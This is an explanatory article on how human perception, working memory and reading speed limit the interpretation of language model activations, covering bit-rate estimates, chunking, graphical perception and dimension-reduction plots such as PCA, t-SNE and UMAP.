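# Human perceptual and cognitive limits on reading the internals of AI models

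## What is there to read inside a language model?

Interpretability is the attempt to understand AI models by examining their internals, not only their outputs. Anyone who runs a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can copy out every number inside it. Reading those numbers is hard because a short text produces millions of them, and a person can attend to only a few things at once. Researchers have tried to help with plots, diagrams, lists of named components and written summaries, but people still have to perceive and remember these. How much those human limits matter depends on what there is to read inside the model.

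### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3, a family of freely downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). A model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each adjusting every list. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

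An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. The length of the list is the model's width. Two components do the adjusting inside a layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each list separately. Both add their results to the list that came in, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write in essence as:

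new activation = old activation + attention's output + MLP's output

An activation at any layer is the token's starting list of numbers plus everything the layers have added so far, and researchers can ask which component added what. The components calculate with another set of numbers, the weights (also called parameters). Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text.

### Neurons, features and graphs

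The obvious thing to read is a single neuron, one of the numbers inside an MLP. Some neurons are easy to name, such as Barez and colleagues' example of one that is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and that pushes the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes it. Many others are hard to name because they respond strongly to several concepts with nothing obvious in common. Researchers call this polysemanticity and usually explain it by superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. This is possible because a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more at nearly right angles. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*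 that attention heads and whole layers do not reliably match single computations either, so moving to bigger parts does not solve the naming problem.

Researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in activations that stand for something a person might name, such as "praise" or "the colour red". Barez and colleagues require that changing a feature's strength changes the model's behaviour correspondingly. They also warn that a model may use concepts people have no word for.

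A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network used to find candidate features. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them, so an analyst can look at a short list of active directions instead of thousands of numbers.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others as a model produced one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents one, made using a relative of the SAE, for a model completing the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" fed into features for their first letters, and these fed into the output "DAG".

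### Counting the numbers

Qwen3-8B is a small model by the standards of 2026. Its technical report gives it 36 layers, and the settings file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives a width of 4,096. One reading of a 1,000-token text, roughly a page and a half of English, produces:

36 layers × 4,096 numbers × 1,000 tokens = 147,456,000 numbers

A person reading one number a second without sleeping would need more than four and a half years to finish. The count of numbers is conservative because it includes only one activation per layer and leaves out the intermediate values inside the layer. The 12,288 MLP neurons in each layer would add another 442 million numbers. Llama 3 8B, a comparable model from Meta, has a similar count. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) lists it at 32 layers and the same width as Qwen, which comes to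 131 million numbers.

The figure is correct, but it is a poor measure of the problem. Bits are a better measure. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Qwen3-8B stores each number in 16 bits, so the activations above take up about 2.4 billion bits. Picking one token out of 151,669 takes at most log₂(151,669), or 17.2 bits, so 1,000 tokens of text take at most 17,200. Ordinary prose needs fewer because much of it is predictable. Anyone who has the weights can recompute every activation from the text, and a fixed calculation cannot produce more information than went into it. The activations therefore contain at most 17,200 bits of new information, about one for every 137,000 bits stored. The same limit applies to text the model writes, since each new token becomes part of the input.

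The model's activations also preserve the text it was given. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard models two different texts almost surely give different activations, even at the last token alone. They made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same activations. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations at one layer. At each position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed numbers. Exceptions can be constructed on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting lists, and the proof does not cover models that round their numbers coarsely. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) takes it as settled that only one text fits a given set of activations in GPT-2, an older model, and treats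 the remaining problem as how to compute that text efficiently.

Strictly speaking, then, a person who has the text and the weights already has all the information in the activations. But Qwen3-8B has 8.19 billion weights, or about 131 billion bits, and nobody has them memorized. A reader who does not know the weights can learn something new about the model from its activations. Having the weights on a disk does not help much, because someone still has to do the arithmetic. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than two centuries to process a single token.

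The reader lacks a description of what the model did that is short enough to reason with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who can see and move every particle in the universe but still does not understand how the whole behaves. They tie understanding to compression, saying that a person understands data when they have an explanation that is shorter than the data and lets them reproduce it or predict more of it. They add that being short is not enough, because a zip file is smaller than the original file but does not help anyone understand it better.

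*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) measures an explanation by its description length, the number of bits needed to send it to somebody else. For an SAE, the message consists of the active features and the means of turning them back into activations. The savings are large but may not be large enough. Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred active features per token, which comes to about 100,000 for a 1,000-token text. That is over a thousand times fewer than the raw numbers, but still as many entries as a novel has words. Researchers also disagree about what to describe. SAEs summarise activations, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to summarise the weights, because the weights do the computing. They split the weights of a small 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any given input.

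### Perception, memory and hours

People who say that nobody can read a model's internals may mean any of three things.

People may be unable to read a model's internals because their senses cannot take in a display of them. Displaying the numbers is easy. At one pixel per number, the 147 million activations would fill 18 ordinary 4K screens. The perceptual question is whether a viewer could tell the shades apart or spot a pattern that matters among them.

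They may mean that a person cannot hold the parts in mind and relate them to one another. Psychologists measure this capacity in chunks, which are familiar groups of items that a person remembers as a single item, and people can hold only a handful at once. A reader can find every label in an attribution graph easy to read and still not understand the graph, if seeing how its paths combine requires keeping forty of them in mind.

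Or they may mean that nobody has the time. An analyst who spent one minute on each token of our 1,000-token text would need almost 17 hours, even if every token were easy to analyse. Barez and colleagues list researcher time among the main resources this kind of analysis requires. They also note that most methods for tracing a computation explain one output token at a time, while the behaviour people worry about may span many tokens.

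Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, already listed the number of chunks in an explanation and the time a user can spend on it as separate factors. They contrasted someone making a decision at a hospital bedside with a scientist who has days to inspect a result. They also listed expertise, because it changes what counts as a chunk. A clinician can remember autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, but a layperson has to remember them separately.

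The distinction matters because a remedy for one limit can leave the others unchanged. A better display may help perception without saving any time. Hiring ten more analysts adds working hours but does not increase how much each one can hold in memory, and the understanding of the model is now divided among eleven people. Defining a new term for a group of old ones reduces how much a reader must hold in mind at once, but only after the reader has spent time learning it.

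Definitions of interpretability have tended to conflate limits on memory with limits on time. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which depends on memory, and then suggests that a person should be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. A large decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can meet the second requirement but fail the first, because anyone can follow a single case down from the root in a minute, while the whole tree may be far too big to keep in mind.

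### Testing whether someone has understood

The most common test is simulatability, which measures how well someone given an explanation can predict what the model will do. The two main forms are forward simulation, where the person sees a new input and predicts the output, and counterfactual simulation, where they see an input with its output and predict the output for a changed version of that input.

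The test is easy to run badly. If the explanation concerns the same case that the person has to predict, it may give the answer away. If the model is usually right, a person can score well by answering the question themselves and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. They tested people on cases other than the explained ones, balanced the cases between the model's successes and its errors, and measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations. They collected over 2,100 responses from 32 undergraduates on five explanation methods for small classifiers. Two methods clearly helped. One, which approximates the model near a given case with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on tabular data by 11 percentage points. The other, which shows a similar past case, raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual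 tests. These were the only two clear results in twenty comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The students' own ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, which is a reason to distrust any study that only asks people whether they feel they understand.

A person may also decline to guess. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore scores explanations on how wide a range of new inputs they let a person make predictions about and how often those predictions are right.

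*ALMANACS* (2023) points out that an "explanation" consisting of a copy of the model's weights would allow perfect prediction with minimal comprehension, so a simulatability score means something only if a person can take in the explanation. This is a particular worry now that researchers often save money by using a language model in place of the human subject. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that these stand-ins scored above 0.7 on several datasets with no explanation at all, on a test where always giving the correct label would score 0.5. When the experimenters hid the names of the labels to block this shortcut, the best-scoring "explanation" was one that leaked the hidden names. Good scores from an automated subject are therefore weak evidence that a person would have learned anything.

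Researchers can also intervene in the model. To test whether a feature stands for some concept, they can strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the output changes as expected. This guards against explanations that fit the outputs but get the mechanism wrong, though the results can also mislead. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one place, yet they could alter the concept by editing a different place. It also describes models in which other parts took over the function of a part that researchers had switched off.

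Mathematical proof is a stricter standard. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports proofs of a minimum accuracy for 151 small models. Such a minimum can always be proved without insight by checking every input, but someone who knows how the model works can skip most of the checking. The proofs that used less understanding did tend to be longer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a shorter proof usually guarantees a lower accuracy, so a good explanation improves the trade-off between a proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees. So far this is a test for very small models.

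The most direct test of an explanation is whether it helps people do the job they needed it for, such as finding a model's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim rank this as the strongest evidence and the most expensive to collect. As a baseline, they suggest measuring how well people do the same job with an explanation written by another person, which experimenters could do more often.

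## How much can a person take in and hold in mind?

Psychologists began measuring how much information people can process in bits in the 1950s, a few years after the engineer Claude Shannon founded information theory, the mathematics of communication. Computer files are also measured in bits, so we can compare a person's reading speed with the 2.4 billion bits of activations that Qwen3-8B produces for a page and a half of text. Even with unlimited time, though, people judge single values coarsely and keep only a few items in mind at once.

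### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. Their first example is an expert typist copying a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters to a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so a keystroke might seem to be worth five or six bits. But English is very predictable, and Shannon estimated that each character adds only about one bit to what a reader could already guess. The typist's rate is therefore:

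2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters. Most people type far more slowly than 120 words a minute. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

The estimate depends on what counts as a different action. Zheng and Meister start from entropy, the average number of bits it takes to specify what a person does in the next second:

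H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of each possible action a. Eight equally likely actions have an entropy of three bits. The measure is the entropy of the actions minus H(A|C), the entropy that remains once an observer knows the task and everything that has happened so far. This remaining variation is subtracted because it is noise. A typist who makes no mistakes types exactly what the manuscript calls for, so H(A|C) is zero. Hitting a different key counts as a different action, but holding the same key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not.

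Slow fingers do not seem to explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so a champion who studied one for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, without having to turn a face correctly until later. Zheng and Meister give similar estimates for other activities:

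| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards (world record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
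| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects at a glance | 30–50 |

"About 10" loosely summarizes estimates that differ by a factor of ten, partly because they count different things. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech counted by its sounds and another of 13 for speech counted by its words. Such differences would matter much less to someone with 2.4 billion bits to read than to someone comparing two displays.

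The senses take in information much faster than people act on it. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye have a capacity of about 1.6 billion. They round this to a billion and get a ratio of 100 million to one between what the senses take in and what a person acts on. The ratio is smaller if measured at the optic nerve, because the retina compresses the signal before it leaves the eye. Zheng and Meister estimate that the nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a calculation from nerve recordings that puts the figure nearer 10 million, which is still a million times the typist's rate.

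Part of the gap arises because the eye processes a whole scene in parallel, while deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. A guest at a party can follow only one of the conversations in the room, and chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Nobody has convincingly explained why deliberate thought is serial. Zheng and Meister point out that the human prefrontal cortex, which they associate with this kind of thinking, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. Whatever the cause, an analyst who wants to follow the paths through an attribution graph has to follow them one at a time.

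### Does the estimate leave out too much?

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the two neuroscientists accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He also called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Reading a model's internals is a conscious task, so the higher rate for movement does not apply to it.

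A more relevant complaint is that the estimate measures decisions and ignores how much people see. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, describes a game in which the player shoots left for a cat and right for a dog. The choice is worth one bit, but the player sees a whole animal in colour, perhaps with a complicated scene around it. Zheng and Meister reply that much of this richness is an illusion. Vision is sharp only within a few degrees of where the eyes point, and the rest seems sharp because it becomes so whenever people look at it. To demonstrate this, they suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table.

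People remember little of a scene in the dinner-party test, but they might have seen the details and lost them before they could answer. George Sperling tested for this kind of loss in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960) by flashing grids of letters for a twentieth of a second. People who tried to report a whole grid of twelve managed only four or five letters. In other trials, a tone just after the flash indicated which row to report, and people could usually give about three of its four letters. They did not know in advance which row it would be, so they must have had about nine of the twelve letters available when the tone sounded. If the tone came a second later, the advantage was gone.

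The objection is therefore partly right. People briefly retain more of what they see than they can report, and a good display can make use of this if the viewer knows what to look for. But the extra detail disappears within about a second unless the viewer picks it out, which is slow, so an analyst cannot glance at a large display of activations and work out the next day what it showed.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises a different doubt, about what the measured rate leaves out. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes a great deal of muscular coordination and correction by touch, but the rate counts only the choice of which face to turn. The measurements also come from behaviour, so they can't show whether people have a faster stream of thought that never reaches their hands or mouths. If they do, it would be of limited use for overseeing AI, because somebody eventually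 has to say what they found.

### Judging a single value

Suppose an analyst wants to read activation values from shades of grey. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collects the classic experiments on this ability, called absolute judgement, in which a person sees, hears or tastes one thing and has to say which member of a known set it is. In one experiment, listeners assigned numbers to tones of different pitch. They never confused two or three tones and seldom confused four, but often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter added, the listeners' answers conveyed no more than about 2.5 bits, enough to tell six tones apart.

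Spreading the tones over a wider range made little difference. Listeners who could tell apart five high tones and, separately, five low ones could not tell apart all ten together. Results were similar for loudness (2.3 bits), saltiness (1.9 bits) and brightness (2.3 bits). The highest result was for the position of a pointer along a line, at up to 3.9 bits. Miller's average across all the attributes was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories.

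A viewer can name only about five levels of brightness, so brightness conveys little of a number that Qwen3-8B stores in 16 bits. Using colour, size and position as well should help, since people easily recognise thousands of words and hundreds of faces, which differ in many ways at once. Extra dimensions do help, but each adds less than it would convey alone. People can judge the position of a point on a line to 3.25 bits, but they judge the position of a dot in a square to 4.6 bits, not twice 3.25. Pitch and loudness together gave 3.1 bits, compared with a total of 4.8 when judged separately.

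The largest test in Miller's collection used sounds that varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness, duration and location, with five values for each. That made 15,625 possible sounds, or almost 14 bits. Listeners' ratings conveyed 7.2 bits, equivalent to identifying about 150 sounds without error. That is far more than the six or so they could identify when only pitch varied, but it is only 1.2 bits per dimension, slightly more than a yes-or-no judgment on each. Miller had no evidence for a limit on the number of dimensions but suspected it was around ten, whereas one activation vector in Qwen3-8B has 4,096.

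Absolute judgement is the hardest version of the task, and Miller lists relative judgement as a way round it. People may easily see the difference between two greys side by side even if they couldn't name either from memory. Showing the same number through several visual attributes also helps. When size, brightness and hue all changed together in one experiment, people's judgements conveyed 4.1 bits, against about 2.7 for one attribute at a time. Combining attributes this way lets people read each number more accurately, but leaves room for fewer numbers in the display.

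### Keeping several things in mind

Miller's article is famous for the claim that people can remember about seven things. He argued that the similar limit of seven in judgement was probably a coincidence, because judgement is limited by the number of bits, while memory is limited by the number of chunks, almost regardless of how much information each chunk contains. If memory were limited in bits, a person who can repeat seven decimal digits, at 3.3 bits each, should manage only two or three random words, at about 10 bits each, but people manage about five.

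Seven is also too high. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviews a wide range of data and concludes that the limit is three to five chunks. People can repeat longer lists of digits partly because they group the digits and rehearse them silently. The best-known visual experiment largely avoids both. Luck and Vogel (1997), in *The Capacity of Visual Working Memory for Features and Conjunctions*, showed people up to twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second. Just under a second later, the squares reappeared, sometimes with one in a new colour. People could almost always tell whether a colour had changed with up to three squares, and did steadily worse from four upwards.

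Luck and Vogel also found that people could remember four features of each object about as well as one. If so, a display could show more features per object without making them harder to remember, but later experiments found that the extra features do make memory worse. Psychologists still disagree about what limits working memory, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) describes rival models in which the limited resource is attention or a set of separate stores.

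For someone studying a mechanism, the relations between the parts are more important than the parts. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people memorise lists of words and then tested them on one word at a time. People made more errors on longer lists, usually by giving a word from the wrong place in the list and very rarely by giving a word that had not been on it. An analyst with the same trouble would remember every feature in a graph but mix up which fed into which.

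*How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment on how many variables people can relate to one another. Participants interpreted bar charts of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. In an AI model, a three-way interaction might be a feature that causes a refusal only when a second feature is inactive and the request is in French. Readers can't work through these variables one by one, because none has a fixed effect on its own. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing. Halford and colleagues concluded that the limit is about four.

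Analysts can partly work around a working-memory limit of four chunks by writing things down. They can record forty features and return to any of them, which lets them study a large graph, but they still consider only a small part at a time and have to work out how the parts fit together. When five features jointly determine an output, writing them down may not be enough, because the analyst still has to find a way to split the problem into smaller ones.

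### Chunks and crowds

Memory is limited by the number of chunks, so a person can hold more by making each chunk larger. Miller describes an experiment by Sidney Smith, who practised renaming groups of binary digits, so that 101, for example, became 5. Smith learned to repeat about 40 binary digits, compared with about nine for an ordinary person. People who had studied the method for only five or ten minutes improved less than expected, apparently because they were still translating one group when the next arrived.

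Experts do something similar without deliberately learning a code. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave players five seconds to look at a position from the middle of a game. A master could then replace about 16 pieces correctly, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were in random positions, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Masters remember more because they recognise familiar groups of pieces and remember each group as a unit, not because they have better memories in general.

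Mathematicians keep definitions short by naming chunks and reusing the names. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. If every term in a definition is replaced with its own definition, all the way down, the text grows exponentially with the number of levels. If the names are kept, definitions stay about the same length at every level. This effect of naming is the best reason to think that people might one day read explanations of very large models.

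Chunking works only when the same groups recur. Chess masters' trouble with random boards suggests that people may have similar trouble with raw activations. An analyst who sees the same feature in hundreds of texts might come to recognise it at once, along with the features that usually appear with it. There is much less to recognise in individual neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. Whether people can learn the groupings that a model itself uses is a separate question.

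The other way around the limits is to judge a group as a whole instead of its individual items. In an experiment that Miller describes, people saw up to 200 or so dots for a fifth of a second and said how many there were. They made no errors with up to five or six dots, and above that they estimated. Miller guessed from the published data that they could distinguish 20 or 30 levels of quantity, compared with the six or seven categories he found for most simple attributes.

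People can judge some properties of a group at a glance, such as its average and spread, which psychologists call ensemble perception. Ariely (2001), in *Seeing Sets*, briefly showed people a group of circles of different sizes. They were good at judging whether a test circle was larger or smaller than the group's average, but little better than chance at telling whether a particular circle had been in the group. Other researchers have reported the same ability for the average expression on a crowd of faces. Myczek and Simons (2008) objected in *Better than Average* that looking at just a few circles would often give an equally good answer, so people may be sampling the group instead of seeing all of it.

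A viewer could tell at a glance that one layer is more active than another, or that its activations are more spread out. This is useful for noticing that something has changed, but much less so for finding one important feature among thousands, because the average activation hardly moves when a single feature becomes active. A designer could give that feature a bright colour, but would need to know which one it was.

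### How long would it take to read everything?

*How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At five characters a word and one bit per character, this is about 20 bits per second. Zheng and Meister base their higher range of 28 to 45 bits per second on the length of eye fixations and the number of letters each one covers. Even 28 bits per second would mean reading about 340 words a minute. Speed readers can reach 700, but they understand less.

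A text of 1,000 tokens has about 750 words, which take a little over three minutes to read. For the activations that Qwen3-8B computes from the same text, the sum at 10 bits per second is:

147,456,000 numbers × 16 bits ÷ 10 bits per second = 235,929,600 seconds

That is about seven and a half years without a break, or almost 33 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A person reading at 50 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range, would need a year and a half without a break. At 10 bits per second, a person would get through about one bit in 8,000 in an eight-hour day.

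The calculation is a fair test of the proposal that people read the numbers themselves, but a misleading estimate of how long it takes to understand what the model did. For someone who has the weights, at most 17,200 bits are new, and reading those at the same rate would take less than half an hour. The calculation also assumes that the reader needs every number exactly. Someone who wants to know whether the model recognised a question as a test needs only one bit, although finding it is difficult.

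In another respect, seven and a half years is too short, because it only allows time to register each number. To understand the numbers, a person must also relate them to each other, a few at a time. The number of bits does not measure this work, since a page of a proof can take a hundred times as long to read as a page of a novel with just as many bits.

A list of features would be more realistic to read. If each of the roughly 100,000 active features for this text had a five-word label, the labels would total half a million words and take 35 hours to read at Brysbaert's rate. An analyst with one hour could read the labels for 28 of the 1,000 tokens, and a person or program would have to choose which 28. The hundred features active at a single token could form 4,950 pairs, and the analyst couldn't tell from the labels which pairs interact.

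## How much high-dimensional structure survives in a flat picture?

Plots are the usual alternative to reading labels one at a time, because a viewer can see how hundreds of points are arranged without remembering any of them. A plot shows each number as something visible, such as a position, a length or a colour, and people read some of these more accurately than others.

### Turning numbers into marks

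Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked ways of showing numbers in a graph by how accurately they expected people to read them. The order was position along a shared scale, position on separate scales, length, direction and angle, area, volume and curvature, and finally shading and colour saturation. Their experiments tested only the top of the ranking. They analysed answers from 51 people who judged what percentage one marked bar or segment was of another. People could compare the positions of the tops when bars stood on the same baseline, but they had to compare lengths when the marked segments sat at different heights inside stacked bars, and their errors were then 1.4 to 2.5 times as large. Errors on pie charts, where people judged angles, were about twice those on bar charts of the same numbers. A later test, *An experiment in graphical perception*, ranked area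 last, behind position, length, angle and slope.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, removed the axes and gridlines and showed 105 people simple marks on a blank square. The typical error was about 9 points out of 100 for position along a line, 11 for length, 15 for saturation, 19 for area and 21 for lightness. People judged the tilt of a line about as accurately as position, so pie charts may be hard to read because the slices' areas and edges compete with their angles. Much of the error for area was systematic. People seemed to judge a square by the length of its side, so they typically rated a square with a quarter of the maximum area at more than half the maximum. Adjusting for this halved the error for area, although Cleveland and McGill advised against rescaling areas because the distortion differs from person to person.

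The best choice also depends on the task. Lee and colleagues flashed groups of marks for a tenth of a second and asked people whether one was different. People did best when it differed in area and only moderately well when it differed in length, although the displays may have contained extra cues that helped with area. A designer who wants one active feature to stand out might therefore enlarge its mark, but should use position if people need to compare the strengths of several features. Hue and shape have no natural order, so they suit categories, such as the language of a prompt, better than quantities.

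Combining several attributes in one mark can make each harder to read. The psychologist Wendell Garner called two dimensions separable if people can attend to one and ignore the other, and integral if changes in one interfere with judging the other. In Lee and colleagues' tests, length and colour were close to separable, since varying a line's colour barely affected judgements of its length. Varying lightness raised the typical error for saturation from 15 points to 22, while varying saturation had little effect on judgements of lightness. Tilt and area were the worst combination, because people judged tilt hardly better than chance when area also varied.

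A scatterplot that uses two positions, size, hue and shape shows five attributes of each point, and an activation in Qwen3-8B has 4,096. The designer could draw many plots instead. A scatterplot matrix has one panel for every pair of dimensions, or d(d − 1)/2 panels for d dimensions. Ten dimensions need only 45 panels, but one layer of Qwen3-8B needs:

4,096 × 4,095 ÷ 2 = 8,386,560 panels

Looking at every pair of the 4,096 numbers, at one panel a second, would take 97 days of continuous viewing. The viewer would probably still miss the feature they were looking for, because a feature is usually a direction that involves many of the numbers at once. If a feature involved all 4,096 equally, a change of one unit along it would move each number by 1/64, so a panel showing two of the numbers would display about 2% of the change's length.

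### Principal component analysis

Dimension reduction places points with many coordinates on a plane or in three-dimensional space, using all the coordinates to decide where each point goes. In a map of activations, each point might be the activation at the last token of one prompt. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the common methods, and works like choosing the angle from which a cloud of points casts the widest shadow:

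1. Average all the activations and subtract the average from each one, so that the cloud is centred on zero.
2. Find the direction along which the points are most spread out. If C is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together, this is the direction w, of length one, that makes wᵀCw as large as possible.
3. Find the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to the first.
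4. Plot each point by how far it lies along these two directions.

Researchers usually report how much of the total variance, a measure of spread, the two directions account for. In a review titled *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn each of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into 768 numbers. The first two directions accounted for 6.6% of the variance, and the plot showed no useful structure. In a dataset of 23,800 mouse brain cells, which the researchers had already reduced to 50 dimensions, the first two directions accounted for 49%, and the plot clearly separated the three main classes of cell.

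A PCA plot that captures a small share of the variance can still be informative. Projection can shrink the distance between two points but can't increase it, so points that are far apart on the plot are at least that far apart in the full space. Points that overlap on the plot may be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, uses PCA to map activations from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary cases form a tight cluster, and cases in which a cue biased the model's judgement lie away from it. The gap must also exist in the full space, but the cluster might not be tight there. The paper argues that the cluster is not an artefact of the method, because multidimensional scaling (MDS), which arranges points so that distances on the plane match the original ones as closely as possible, gave a similar picture. This is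 weaker support than it appears because, as de Bodt and colleagues note, the simplest form of MDS is equivalent to PCA when it uses straight-line distances, and other forms still have only two dimensions. The paper's separate count of how many dimensions the bias occupies is better evidence, because it does not depend on a flat picture.

### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE, which dates from 2008, keeps close neighbours together and largely discards longer distances:

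1. For each point i, t-SNE converts the distance to every other point j into a neighbour score proportional to exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²), which is close to zero for all but the nearest points. It sets the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The analyst chooses that number, called the perplexity.
2. It places all the points on a plane, either at random or in their PCA positions.
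3. It computes a second set of scores from the distances on the plane, proportional to 1/(1 + dᵢⱼ²).
4. It moves the points to make the second set of scores match the first as closely as possible. In effect, neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other until the arrangement settles.

UMAP, which dates from 2018, links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the resulting network using forces similar to t-SNE's. Its attraction is stronger, which makes clusters more compact. De Bodt and colleagues applied both methods to the same lists of numbers for the Wikipedia paragraphs that PCA had turned into a blur, and found many clusters on recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. UMAP separated the broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries.

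These steps also lose information about how dense clusters are and how far apart they are. Because σᵢ is larger where points are sparse, a loose cluster and a dense one can look much the same on the map. Two points in different clusters have a neighbour score near zero whether the clusters are far apart or extremely far apart, so the distance between clusters on the map means little. The map can also change with the starting positions and the perplexity.

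### What a plane has no room for

Some distortion is unavoidable for any method. On a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Three dimensions allow four such points, and n dimensions allow n + 1. In the 4,096 dimensions of a Qwen3-8B activation, 4,097 points could all be equally far apart, and no flat map could preserve those equal distances. With just 100 of them on a plane, the most distant pair would be at least nine times as far apart as the closest pair.

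Real data can come close to this case. Distances between points in many dimensions tend to be similar, and de Bodt and colleagues say this is why MDS also produced a blur from the Wikipedia paragraphs. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites a theoretical result that any method with a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents which points are neighbours for almost all possible datasets. But most possible datasets have no particular structure, and researchers map data that they expect to have some.

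In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) compared earlier tests of which methods suit which tasks. They recommend t-SNE and UMAP for identifying neighbours, outliers and clusters, and PCA and MDS for comparing distances and densities. With the geometry above, this gives a rough guide:

| What the viewer wants to know | PCA | t-SNE or UMAP |
|---|---|---|
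| Which points are close neighbours? | Often misleading, because distant points can overlap | The better guide |
| Are there separate clusters? | Shows them only if they differ along the two plotted directions | Usually shows them, but can exaggerate the gaps |
| How spread out is a cluster? | Shows its spread along the plotted directions only | Not reliable |
| How far apart are two clusters? | At least as far as they look | Not reliable |

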